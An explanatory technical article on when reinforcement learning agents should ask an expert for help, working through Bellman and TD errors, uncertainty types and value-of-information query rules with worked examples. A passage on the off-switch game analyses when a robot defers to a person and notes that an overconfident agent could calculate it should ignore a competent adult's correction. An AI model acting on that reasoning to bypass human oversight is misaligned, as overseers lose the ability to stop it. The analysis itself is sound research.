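# Using Bellman errors and value uncertainty to decide when a reinforcement learning agent should ask for help

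## Value functions, Bellman errors and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The agent may steer a robot, play a game or operate a website. In many of these uses, a person or a stronger program can step in when the agent asks for help. That help takes time or money, so the agent needs a rule for asking often enough to avoid mistakes the expert would have prevented, but not so often that the expert does the whole job. Many such rules start from the agent's value function, which is its estimate of how much reward it will receive in the future.

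Suppose a delivery robot stands at a junction and has to reach a goal. Its situation at any moment is the state, and its possible moves are the actions. One action takes it through a short passage with a wet floor beside an open stairwell. With probability 0.8 it reaches the goal and receives a reward of +10, and with probability 0.2 it slides into the stairwell and receives −10. Either way the episode ends. The other action is a detour, which gives a reward of −1 and brings the robot to a dry cell. From there, one more step is certain to reach the goal and its +10. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) uses larger grids of this sort with a slippery floor, where a move goes where the agent intended with probability 0.45 and in a random direction otherwise.

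A policy $\pi$ is the agent's way of choosing an action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected return is $0.8 \cdot 10 + 0.2 \cdot (-10) = 6$ for the short passage and $-1 + 0.9 \cdot 10 = 8$ for the detour, so the robot should take the detour.

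### The Bellman equation and three kinds of error

The numbers 6 and 8 are Q-values. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. Q-values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the state that follows, $a'$ is the action the policy picks there, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything random in that step. The value of an action equals the expected reward now plus the discounted value of what comes next. Agents that learn the best policy replace $Q^\pi(s',a')$ with the largest Q-value in $s'$.

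A learning agent has only an estimate $Q$, which can be wrong in ways that Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, separate with three definitions:

- Value error, the distance from the truth: $\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$
- Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation when the estimate stands on both: $\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}[\, r + \gamma Q(s',a') \,]$
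- TD error (for "temporal difference"), the same gap computed from one observed transition: $\delta = Q(s,a) - (r + \gamma Q(s',a'))$

Many algorithms write the TD error with the opposite sign, which leaves its size unchanged.

Suppose the robot overrates the dry cell on the detour, valuing the step from there at 12 instead of 10, and uses that figure to calculate the detour's value as $-1 + 0.9 \cdot 12 = 9.8$. At the junction, the detour now has a value error of 1.8 but a Bellman error of zero, because the two estimates agree. The Bellman error appears one step later, at the dry cell, where the robot estimates 12 but receives a reward of 10. But Fujimoto and colleagues restate the standard result that the Bellman error is zero for every state and action exactly when the value error is also zero for every state and action.

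An agent can compute only some of these quantities from its own experience. The value error requires the true $Q^\pi$. In a simulator, an engineer can estimate it by restarting the robot from the same cell many times and averaging the returns, but a deployed agent usually cannot do this. The TD error requires only a single transition. The Bellman error is the TD error averaged over all possible outcomes of the step, so the agent needs either the transition probabilities or many samples of the same action in the same state. If neither the environment nor the policy is random, the TD error equals the Bellman error, and one transition is enough.

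On the wet floor the two differ greatly. Suppose the robot's estimate for the short passage is exactly right, at 6. A safe crossing produces a TD error of $6 - 10 = -4$, and a fall produces $6 - (-10) = 16$. Their weighted average is zero, as it should be for a correct estimate. The weighted average of their squares is 64, and it stays at 64 however long the robot trains. A robot that asked for help after large TD errors would keep asking on the wet floor long after it had nothing left to learn about it.

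### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in outcomes that more data would not remove, given what the agent observes. After ten thousand crossings, the robot knows the odds of crossing the wet passage safely but still cannot predict how the next crossing will end. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, and more data would reduce it. After only two crossings, both safe, the robot has little basis for telling whether the passage is safe 80 percent of the time or 99 percent.

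You can't tell from a single probability which kind of uncertainty is present. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would assign a probability of one half to each answer in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to an agent that must decide immediately, but it starts to matter when the agent can refuse or delay the decision, or act to reduce its uncertainty. An agent with an expert on call can do this by asking for help.

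The phrase "given what the agent observes" belongs in the definition because an outcome with a hidden cause looks random to an agent that cannot see the cause. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent on its way from an office to a printer. It may end up in either of two places that both look like "hall" but require different actions. If turning left leads to the goal from one hall and into the stairwell from the other, and the agent arrives in each equally often, then turning left earns +10 half the time and −10 half the time. Nothing random happens in either hall, but the rewards look random to the agent because it cannot tell which hall it is in.

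Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a benchmark that adds several sorts of randomness to Atari games, split the variance an agent faces accordingly. For an observation $o$, with $b(s \mid o)$ the probability that the true state is $s$:

$$\mathrm{Var}[s' \mid o,a] = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[\mathrm{Var}[s' \mid s,a]\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{s \sim b}\big[\mathbb{E}[s' \mid s,a]\big]$$

The term before the plus sign is real chance, and the term after it comes from not knowing the state. For the return in the two halls, the first term is 0 and the second is 100. More visits to the halls will not lower the 100, so it counts as aleatoric for this robot. A memory of the route or a better sensor might lower it, and an expert with a map could remove it with one answer. Singi and colleagues include this case in one of their tests, where the agent sees only a five-by-five patch of cells around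 itself and the expert sees everything. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude more generally that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the setting, because adding an input feature can turn aleatoric uncertainty into uncertainty the learner can resolve.

Hidden states also complicate the definitions of error. *Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) studies a corridor in which several cells look identical to the agent but have different values, so no single number is the correct value of what it sees. Ordinary Q-learning, the standard method for estimating Q-values from TD errors, made no progress even in very short corridors. A variant that repeats the same action until the observation changes soon found the best policy.

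The Bellman error can be impossible to determine, however much data the learner collects. *Conditions on Features for Temporal Difference-Like Methods to Converge* (2019) presents an example by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto with two environments. One has two states, and the other has three, two of which look the same to the learner. Both environments generate the same observations and rewards with the same probabilities, so the learner cannot tell which one it is in. But for a value estimate of zero everywhere, the mean squared Bellman error is 0 in the two-state environment and 2/3 in the three-state one.

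More data also doesn't always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem with two places. All training data come from the first, where outcomes are fair coin flips. At the second, a hidden bit fixes the outcome. The uncertainty about that outcome is epistemic, since an observer who knew the bit would have none. Yet no amount of training data reveals the bit, while one observation at the second place does. In a noisy version where training reaches the second place with a small probability $\eta$, the uncertainty does shrink, but the number of samples required grows as $1/\eta$. The construction is artificial, but it fits a robot whose training never took it through a certain door. An expert's answer can reduce that robot's uncertainty about what lies beyond the door, even though more training on the old routes cannot.

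*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues more broadly that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct mathematical quantities and then treat these as the same. It proposes starting with the decision and its loss, and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action under the decision-maker's current beliefs. This is the variance under squared error and the entropy under logarithmic loss. For a robot choosing between asking and acting, the loss is the return it forgoes by choosing wrongly, which does not necessarily correspond to either variance or entropy.

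### The query problem

A query is a request to an expert, usually for the action to take in the current state. At every step, the query rule uses some signal to decide whether the agent asks or acts alone. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) formalises the task as a choice between a novice and an expert. The rule takes the current state and internal features of the novice's policy, and selects whose action to execute. Each use of the expert reduces the reward by $\alpha \bar{R}$, where $\bar{R}$ is the expert's average reward per step and the user sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$, an agent that always uses the expert earns a total reward of about zero.

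Other work limits the number of calls instead of penalizing each one. Singi and colleagues' agent works under such a limit and makes a call whenever its signal exceeds a threshold. Each call leaves fewer for later, and the answer also changes which states the agent will meet next. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) therefore treats an estimate of the chance of success as insufficient for deciding when to ask, and adds a model of how help changes later states.

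Agents ask for help either to act well now or to learn. To act well now, an agent needs an expert whose action is better than its own, whatever the source of its uncertainty. In the slippery grids used by Singi and colleagues, the expert's moves never slip, so asking for help beside a trap removes a danger that is due purely to chance. To learn, an agent needs answers that will improve its later decisions, and the same request would teach it nothing if it already knew the odds of slipping.

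Methods also differ in when the agent asks. In much of the older work, it asks during training, in order to learn. In DAgger (2011), an imitation method, the expert supplies actions for the states the learner reaches, with no limit on the number of requests. According to *When and What to Teach* (2026), SafeDAgger (2016) queries only where it predicts that the learner will deviate, and ThriftyDAgger (2022) works to an explicit budget. *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (2021) allows 25,000 pieces of advice over five million training steps and then scores the agent without advice, which is the natural test when the purpose is learning.

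Singi and colleagues, and Danesh and colleagues, study agents that train without an expert and ask for help once deployed. Danesh and colleagues add distribution shift, where the agent has mastered its training tasks and then meets unfamiliar ones. An agent can also ask for help either to stay safe or to learn, both during training and after deployment. For example, a robot in training may ask only to avoid breaking itself, and a deployed agent may keep learning from the answers it receives.

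A good uncertainty signal should meet different requirements in training and in use. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) require that epistemic uncertainty fall as an agent trains longer in one environment, and that it be higher in use when the environment differs greatly from the training one. A signal can meet the first requirement and fail the second, for instance if training shrinks it everywhere, even in states the agent has never visited.

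Query rules based on the value function use three kinds of signal. The Bellman error, usually approximated through TD errors, measures how inconsistent the agent's value estimates are from one step to the next. Return variance measures how much returns vary under a fixed policy. An agent can learn it alongside its Q-values through a similar recursion on the squared return. The posterior variance of the value measures how much a Q-value differs across the environments still compatible with the data. Agents approximate it with an ensemble of separately trained value estimates or with an uncertainty Bellman equation.

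## Working out what a query is worth

A query is worth the return that the agent gains by hearing the answer before it acts. Suppose the agent doesn't know which of several environments it is in and gives each of them a probability. Every environment has its own Q-values. An agent that acts alone must pick one action to cover all of these environments, and the best it can do is take the action with the highest average Q-value. If it first asks an expert who knows the environment and names the best action, it takes the right action whichever environment it is in. The gain is

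$$\text{value of the query} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q(s,a)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

where both averages run over the agent's beliefs about the environment. The agent should ask when this value exceeds the cost of the query. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) describes the same rule in medical expert systems, which recommend a test if and only if the value of its information exceeds its cost.

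Suppose that after two safe crossings of the wet passage, the delivery robot considers two safety rates equally likely, 80 percent and 99 percent. The passage is then worth either 6 or 9.8, an average of 7.9, so the robot acting alone would take the detour, which is worth 8. A perfect expert would send it through the passage in the 99 percent case and along the detour in the other, for an average of 8.9. The query is worth the difference, 0.9, so the robot should ask if the penalty for a question is 0.5 but not if it is 1.

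The value of a query to a perfect expert is never negative, because in every environment the best action is at least as good as the one the agent would have picked alone. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) gives the general result that receiving and using perfect information cannot lower expected utility. The value is zero exactly when one action is best, or tied for best, in every environment the agent considers possible. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022), which uses the value of information to choose which data to label, gives the same condition, that information has value when the agent is uncertain between states that call for different actions.

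Chance plays no separate part in the formula, since each Q-value already averages over it.

### Four states

Each of the following states offers two actions, and a query costs 1 in all of them.

- A: Both actions pay 0 or 20 on the toss of a coin that the agent knows to be fair.
- B: Both actions lead to the same room. The room is worth a fixed amount, 0 or 20, and the agent thinks the two equally likely.
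- C: One action pays 10. The other pays a fixed amount, 0 or 20, and the agent again thinks the two equally likely.
- D: The agent is sure that action 1 pays 10 and action 2 pays 0. In fact action 1 pays −50.

| State | Expected return acting alone | Expected return with a perfect answer | Value of the query, as the agent computes it | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | No |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0 | No |
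| C | 10 | 15 | 5 | Yes |
| D | 10 | 10 | 0 (really 50) | No |

In state A the payoffs have a high variance of 100, but the agent knows that both actions have a Q-value of 10, so an expert who can only name an action can't improve its expected return. If the expert can instead take over and collect the 20 without tossing the coin, the query is worth 20 − 10 = 10, and the agent should ask even though it has nothing to learn. The navigation expert of Singi and colleagues has a similar advantage, because its moves never slip. For such an expert, we replace the term $\mathbb{E}[\max_a Q(s,a)]$ with the expected return when the expert handles the step. The value of a query therefore depends on what the expert can do as well as on what the agent doesn't know.

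State B is the reverse case. The agent doesn't know what is in the room and could find out with one look, but no answer would change where it goes. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a study of agents that are penalized each time they observe a reward, gives an example in which the agent should ideally query only the two rightmost states of an environment, because it will pass through the others whatever it does.

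In state C, the expert is equally likely to name an action with a return of 10 or one with a return of 20, for an average of 15. The uncertain action has a posterior variance of 100, as both actions do in state B, so a rule based only on the largest posterior variance treats the two states the same. A rule based on the difference between the two Q-values can separate them, because that difference is always 0 in B and either +10 or −10 in C.

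State D is the worst case for the formula. A perfect expert would name action 2, and the agent would receive 0 instead of −50. But the agent gives no probability to −50, so it computes a value of 0 and goes ahead. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reach the same limit by another route. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for a person to allow or stop it. If the action is worth $U$ to the person and the person chooses rationally, the gain from waiting is

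$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

This is the query formula with two actions, one worth $U$ and the other worth 0. When the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution, the gain goes to zero as the standard deviation does, even if the mean is wrong. Calculating the gain more accurately from the same beliefs therefore won't help in state D. The agent needs beliefs that allow for a large mistake, or someone else has to judge what is at stake.

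### The value of perfect information

Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998), in *Bayesian Q-learning*, applied this reasoning to exploration, where an agent must decide whether an untested action is worth trying. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over each Q-value instead of a single estimate. For one action $a$, it works out what it would gain by learning the true Q-value, $q$. Let $a_1$ be the action with the highest average Q-value and $a_2$ the runner-up. The new knowledge pays only if it changes the choice, which can happen in two ways:

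- If $a$ is not $a_1$ and $q$ turns out higher than $\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a_1)]$, the agent switches to $a$ and gains $q - \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a_1)]$.
- If $a$ is $a_1$ and $q$ turns out lower than $\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a_2)]$, the agent switches to $a_2$ and gains $\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a_2)] - q$.

Averaging this gain over the agent's beliefs gives the value of perfect information (VPI) about $a$. The agent then takes the action whose average Q-value plus VPI is highest. Trying an action once gives only partial information about its true Q-value, so the VPI is an upper bound on the value of a single exploratory step.

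In state C the VPI of the uncertain action is 5, the same as the value of the query. The two values differ when more actions are uncertain, because the VPI measures only the benefit of learning one action's value, while the expert compares all the actions. Suppose there are three independent actions, each equally likely to have a fixed reward of 0 or 20. Learning the true value of one is worth 5. Asking which is best is worth 7.5, since there is a 7/8 chance that at least one of them gives 20.

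VPI gives the wrong answer for a query in state B. It comes to 5 for either action because it is calculated as if the agent could learn that one action leads to 20 while the other stays at its average of 10. This can't happen, because both actions lead to the same room. Dearden and colleagues assume that beliefs about different actions are independent, and they acknowledge that this is likely to fail because the Bellman equation makes the values depend on each other.

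An agent can avoid the error by reasoning about whole environments. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes how an agent can draw environments at random from its beliefs and solve each one for its Q-values. To estimate a query's value, the agent averages the largest Q-value from each environment, then subtracts the highest average Q-value of any action. In state B, both actions have the same Q-value in every sampled environment, so the result is 0. The method needs accurate solutions, because random errors that differ between actions raise the average of the maxima and make a query look more valuable than it is.

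### Importance advising and the low-value trigger

Estimating a query's value this way requires a set of possible environments, but many agents have only one set of Q-values, so designers have used simpler signals.

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied a trained agent that teaches a beginner by suggesting actions, but only a limited number of times. They reasoned that a game has calm moments, when any move will do, and tense ones, when a single move can win or lose it. In their importance advising, the teacher saves its advice for states where the gap between its best and worst Q-values reaches a threshold:

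$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The gap is what the student would lose by taking the worst action instead of the best. The gain from the advice is $\max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$, where $b$ is the action the student would have taken without it. The gain never exceeds the gap, but it may be far smaller. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and −50 and the student was about to take the one worth 9.9, the gap is 60 and the gain is 0.1.

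Torrey and Taylor point out that their teacher wastes advice on states where the student already intends the correct action. In a variant called mistake correcting, the student announces its action and the teacher steps in only if the action is wrong and the gap is large. They also tried having the teacher predict the student's action. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, the teacher predicted correctly at most about 50 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three actions.

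The gap depends on whose Q-values are used to compute it. In state D, a teacher that knows the true payoffs finds a gap of 50 and gives advice, although the student sees no reason to ask. However, the teacher has to watch every step. A student that computes the gap from its own average Q-values gets 0 in A, B and C, and 10 in D. If it asks when the gap is large, it misses C, the only state where its own beliefs justify a query. Torrey and Taylor report that Clouse had earlier used the same measure to approximate a learner's confidence. Under that interpretation, the student asks when the gap is small, so it asks in A, B and C and wastes two of its three queries.

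In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020), the student asks for advice when its epistemic uncertainty is high. This worked better than importance advising in a grid world and in the Atari game Pong. Epistemic uncertainty reflects what the student doesn't know, which the teacher's gap leaves out, but a student relying on it alone would also ask in state B.

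Another simple rule is to ask when the best Q-value is low. *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?* (Bennetot, Charisi and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2020) tests this rule on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with three disks. Whenever the agent's best Q-value fell below a preset number, an expert made the move. The agent asked constantly at first, then began to solve the puzzle by itself after about ten episodes. It needed far fewer moves than an agent without help, but it did about as well when the expert simply took turns with it. Bennetot and colleagues attributed this lack of advantage to the trigger being so simple, and suggested measuring the agent's uncertainty instead.

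A low Q-value can mean that the agent is in a bad position, or just that the reward is far away. The puzzle's only reward is 100 for the move that reaches the goal, and the discount factor is 0.8. With perfect Q-values, the best move is worth 100 when the goal is one move away, 51.2 when it is four away and 26.2 when it is seven away. With a threshold of 50, an agent that had mastered the puzzle would still ask for help whenever the goal was five or more moves away. In the four states above, the agent's best average Q-value is always 10, so the low-value trigger makes it ask in all of them or in none.

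### Experts who make mistakes

If the expert is fallible and the agent always follows the advice, the return from asking is the average value of the actions the expert would name. Suppose that in state C the expert names the better action with probability $p$. Asking then yields $5 + 10p$ on average, so the query is worth $10p - 5$. This is 5 for a perfect expert and 3 for one who is right 80 percent of the time. At 60 percent, the query's value equals the query cost of 1, and below 50 percent the agent does better alone even if there is no query cost.

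Experts are more likely to make mistakes when actions are close in value than when one is clearly better. Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, model this by assuming that the expert names action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means a more reliable expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the two-action form of this model, in which the person allows an action worth $U$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-U/\beta})$. If the robot is certain that $U = 10$ and $\beta$ is also 10, the person allows the action 73 percent of the time, so waiting for permission yields 7.3 on average instead of 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But the same calculation would lead an agent in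 state D, which is equally certain and wrong, to ignore a competent adult.

An agent can also treat the advice as evidence and decide for itself. If the expert's answer is $o$, the value of the query becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)\mid o]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)]$$

Suppose the agent in state C thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the uncertain action pays 20, and the expert is right 70 percent of the time. Following the advice blindly yields 9 on average, 1 less than acting alone. If the agent instead weighs the advice against its own estimate, a recommendation of the uncertain action raises that action's expected payoff only to about 7.4. The agent therefore takes the certain 10 whatever the expert says, so the query is worth 0. Advice that the agent is free to ignore can't have a negative value before subtracting the query cost, as long as the agent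 is right about how reliable the expert is.

Learning agents don't yet handle fallible experts consistently well. Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, compared methods that consult an expert controller during reinforcement learning, using controllers that were badly tuned, biased in their actions or given noisy observations. No method was best in every case, and one, IBRL, did worse than learning without an expert when the expert was about as good as the learner could become by itself.

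Having a better-informed expert doesn't always make the assistant defer more. In *The Off-Switch Game* the person knows what the action is worth, but in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) the person and the assistant each see only part of the situation. In that game, giving the person more information never lowers the expected payoff under the best joint plan, but it can make the assistant defer less often under that plan.

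### Answers that help with later decisions

The formula so far counts only the decision at hand. The robot at the junction gains 0.9 from asking about the wet passage, which is less than the query cost of 1. But if it has ten deliveries to make, one answer settles the best route for all of them and is worth 9, ignoring discounting between deliveries. Without asking, the robot would keep taking the detour and learn nothing more about the passage.

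Cohn, Maxim and colleagues (2010), in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, extend the calculation to later decisions by comparing whole policies. The agent works out its best policy under its current beliefs, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and its best policy after asking $q$ and hearing $o$, $\pi_{\text{new}}$. With $V_M^{\pi}$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, the gain from the answer is

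$$\text{Gain}(q,o) = \mathbb{E}_{M \mid q,o}\big[V_M^{\pi_{\text{new}}}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{M \mid q,o}\big[V_M^{\pi_{\text{old}}}\big]$$

The agent averages this gain over the possible answers and asks the question with the largest average gain minus cost, provided the result is positive. The old and new policies must both be evaluated under the agent's beliefs after the answer. In state B, if the agent learns that the room is worth 0, its expected return falls from 10 to 0. Comparing expected returns before and after the answer would count this as a loss of 10, although the answer did no harm. The gain as Cohn and colleagues define it is 0, because both policies lead to the same room.

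They tested the rule on small problems, with an operator who always answered correctly. In a grid of nine cells where the agent didn't know how reliably its moves worked, asking questions selected with the rule raised the return by 0.715 on average, against 0.382 for random questions. The best single question, picked with hindsight, gained 0.740. Using the rule, the agent asked about the cell on the best route where a wrong move would reduce the return the most.

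The follow-up by Cohn, Durfee and Singh compared this gain-based rule with asking about the state where the agent was least sure which action the operator would prefer. The uncertainty-based rule does not account for how likely the agent is to reach the state or how much reward a mistake there would lose. In a 21-by-21 grid with a discount factor of 0.2, where only the next few rewards mattered, it did no better than asking random questions. With a discount factor of 0.99, it did better than the gain-based rule by the fourth and fifth questions, because the gain-based rule is optimal for one question but not for a series.

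The rule is "myopic", meaning it values each question as if no other would follow. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10, and another gives 20 if two hidden switches are in the same position and 0 otherwise. The agent thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down, and an expert will report one switch per question. Learning the position of one switch leaves the chance of a match at one half, so either question alone is worth 0. Both together are worth 5 and asking them reduces the reward by only 2, but a myopic agent would never ask the first. Considering every possible series of questions would solve this, but the number of series grows too fast for most problems.

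When the expert is available only during training, a query is valuable only for improving later decisions. In *SynAct* (2026), an expert reviews a limited number of a language-model agent's decisions, chosen because they seem the most consequential, and writes a reusable rule from them. The agent later works alone and applies the rule when a failure matches the pattern the rule describes. How much such a query is worth therefore depends on how often that pattern recurs.

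The agent can also get an answer by acting, if the expert will correct a mistake afterwards. The return from acting alone is then higher than $\max_a \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a)]$, so asking first gains less. Suppose that in state C the expert can reverse a wrong choice, which reduces the return by 0.5. The agent has an even chance of needing the correction, so acting first yields 15 − 0.25 = 14.75, while asking first yields 15 − 1 = 14. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) built this comparison into a language-model assistant that decides whether to ask what a user meant. In tests on household tasks, with another language model playing the user, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times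 as many questions. In a question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often calculated that asking first had no advantage.

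## Using the Bellman error as a warning signal

An agent that learns from TD errors already computes one at every step, so a query rule can reuse them with almost no extra computation. Repeated prediction errors in one part of the environment can be a reason to ask for help there, but TD errors are an unreliable guide. The wet passage produces large TD errors even when the robot has nothing left to learn about it, and the overrated detour produces none at the junction.

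### What a squared TD error contains

The agent compares its estimate $Q(s,a)$ with the target $y = r + \gamma Q(s',a')$. The TD error is $\delta = Q(s,a) - y$, and the Bellman error is $\epsilon = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}[y]$. Positive and negative TD errors cancel in an average, so a rule based on their size usually squares them before averaging.

To see what the square contains, write the TD error as $\delta = \epsilon - (y - \mathbb{E}[y])$. Squaring the right-hand side gives $\epsilon^2$, plus $(y - \mathbb{E}[y])^2$, minus a cross term $2\epsilon(y - \mathbb{E}[y])$ that averages to zero. What remains is

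$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \epsilon^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y)$$

The squared Bellman error shrinks as the agent's estimates become consistent, but the part of the target's variance that comes from chance remains.

In state A, where both actions give a reward of 0 or 20 depending on a fair coin toss, the correct estimate is 10. Every toss gives a TD error of +10 or −10, so the squared error is always 100, even after a million tosses. In state B, where the room's value is fixed at either 0 or 20, an estimate of 10 also gives a squared error of 100 on the first visit. This error is entirely Bellman error, and the agent can correct it after one visit. The same is true of the uncertain action in state C. In state D, the agent expects 10 and receives −50, so the squared error is 3,600. This is by far the largest signal of the four, but the agent gets it only after the loss has occurred.

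From one visit, the agent can't tell A from B. It sees a single outcome, computes a squared error of 100 and has no way of knowing how much of that is chance. This is the double-sampling problem, which Fujimoto and colleagues trace to a 1995 paper by Baird. The remedy is to take the same action in the same state twice and draw two independent outcomes. If their TD errors are $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, then

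$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_1 \delta_2] = \epsilon^2$$

because independent deviations from the average cancel in the product. In state A the product is +100 as often as −100, so it averages zero. In state B both errors are the same, and the product is always 100. A simulator can return the agent to the same state for a second draw, but a robot that has just slipped cannot go back to the moment before it stepped on the wet floor.

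Q-learning works without the second draw. It treats the target as fixed and moves its estimate in proportion to $\delta$, whose average is the Bellman error, so the noise averages out over many steps. The variance enters only when a rule squares the errors before averaging them. In a small grid, the agent could average the signed errors from $n$ visits to the same state and then square the result, which leaves only $\mathrm{Var}(y)/n$ of the noise. With 100 visits, the result for state A would be about 1 instead of 100. A robot that relies on camera images almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so it has to use single samples.

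### Small Bellman errors with large value errors

Even an exact Bellman error is an unreliable guide to the value error. Let $\Delta$ be the value error, so that $Q = Q^\pi + \Delta$, and put this into both sides of the Bellman equation. The true values cancel, which leaves the identity that Fujimoto and colleagues build on:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

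The Bellman error is the difference between the value error now and the discounted value error one step later. If the agent is wrong by similar amounts at both steps, the two errors nearly cancel. The delivery robot overrated the detour by 1.8 and the dry cell, one step later, by 2, so its Bellman error at the junction is $1.8 - 0.9 \cdot 2 = 0$.

Fujimoto and colleagues compare two faulty value functions with a discount factor of 0.99. The first is too high by 100 in every state, so its Bellman error is $100 - 0.99 \cdot 100 = 1$. The second is randomly too high or too low by 1 in each state. The size of its Bellman error is 0.01 when two successive errors have the same sign and 1.99 when they have opposite signs, for an average of 1. A monitor based only on the size of the Bellman error would rate the two functions as equally good, although the first is a hundred times further from the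 true values.

That example is less of a problem for a query rule, because an agent that overestimates every value by 100 still ranks its actions correctly, so an expert's answer would change nothing. Random errors of 1 can do more harm, since they can reverse a close decision. The most dangerous errors are shared by all the states along one route and absent from the others. Suppose the detour runs through fifty cells, and the robot's value estimates along it are consistent with each other but all derive from a wrong estimate for the last cell. The robot then chooses the wrong route at the junction and sees no Bellman error until it reaches the end.

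Applying the identity again at each later step gives the value error as a discounted sum of Bellman errors:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \epsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where the sum starts from $(s,a)$ and follows the policy. This is the best theoretical argument for using the signal. If every Bellman error ahead of the agent is small, the value error is small too, and it can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest of them. Fujimoto and colleagues derive limits in both directions. For the largest errors in the environment,

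$$\frac{\max|\epsilon|}{1+\gamma} \;\le\; \max|\Delta| \;\le\; \frac{\max|\epsilon|}{1-\gamma}$$

and they give the same limits for averages over the states the policy visits. With a discount factor of 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 allows an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

The upper limit on the average value error requires the distribution of states to stay the same from one step to the next, a condition the proof uses without stating. In an episode with a fixed start, the distribution changes. If an episode always runs through the same sequence of states and the only Bellman error comes at step 500, the average value error is five times the supposed limit. The limit on the largest error does not require this condition.

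Both limits also require the Bellman error in every state that the policy can reach, but an agent has data on only some of them. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and one action. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero, and the data contain the step from the first state to the second but nothing about what follows. If the agent values the second state at 100 and the first at 99, the Bellman error on its data is $99 - 0.99 \cdot 100 = 0$, while the value error in the first state is 99. The Bellman error is also zero for any other value of the second state, as long as the agent values the first at 0.99 times that number. The Bellman error can also be large in a state whose value is correct. If the agent correctly values the first state at 0 but values the second at −100, the Bellman error in the first state is 99.

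This matters for an agent that asks for help under distribution shift, because its value estimates for unfamiliar states have never been checked against observed outcomes. Low Bellman errors on the training routes don't limit how wrong those estimates can be, or how far their errors spread back into the estimates for familiar states.

### Tests on simulated robots

In 2022, Fujimoto and colleagues measured how often these problems occur in practice. They trained a policy for three million steps on each of five standard tasks in which a simulated body has to run or walk. They then fixed the policy and tried to estimate its values from a million recorded steps. Some datasets came from the policy itself, and others came from noisy versions of it. Each noisy version took a random action with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5 and added noise to its other actions. The simulator and the policy were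 both deterministic, so the TD error equalled the Bellman error and double sampling was not needed. To find the true values, they reset the simulator to a recorded state and ran the policy for 1,000 steps.

They compared three ways of learning the values:

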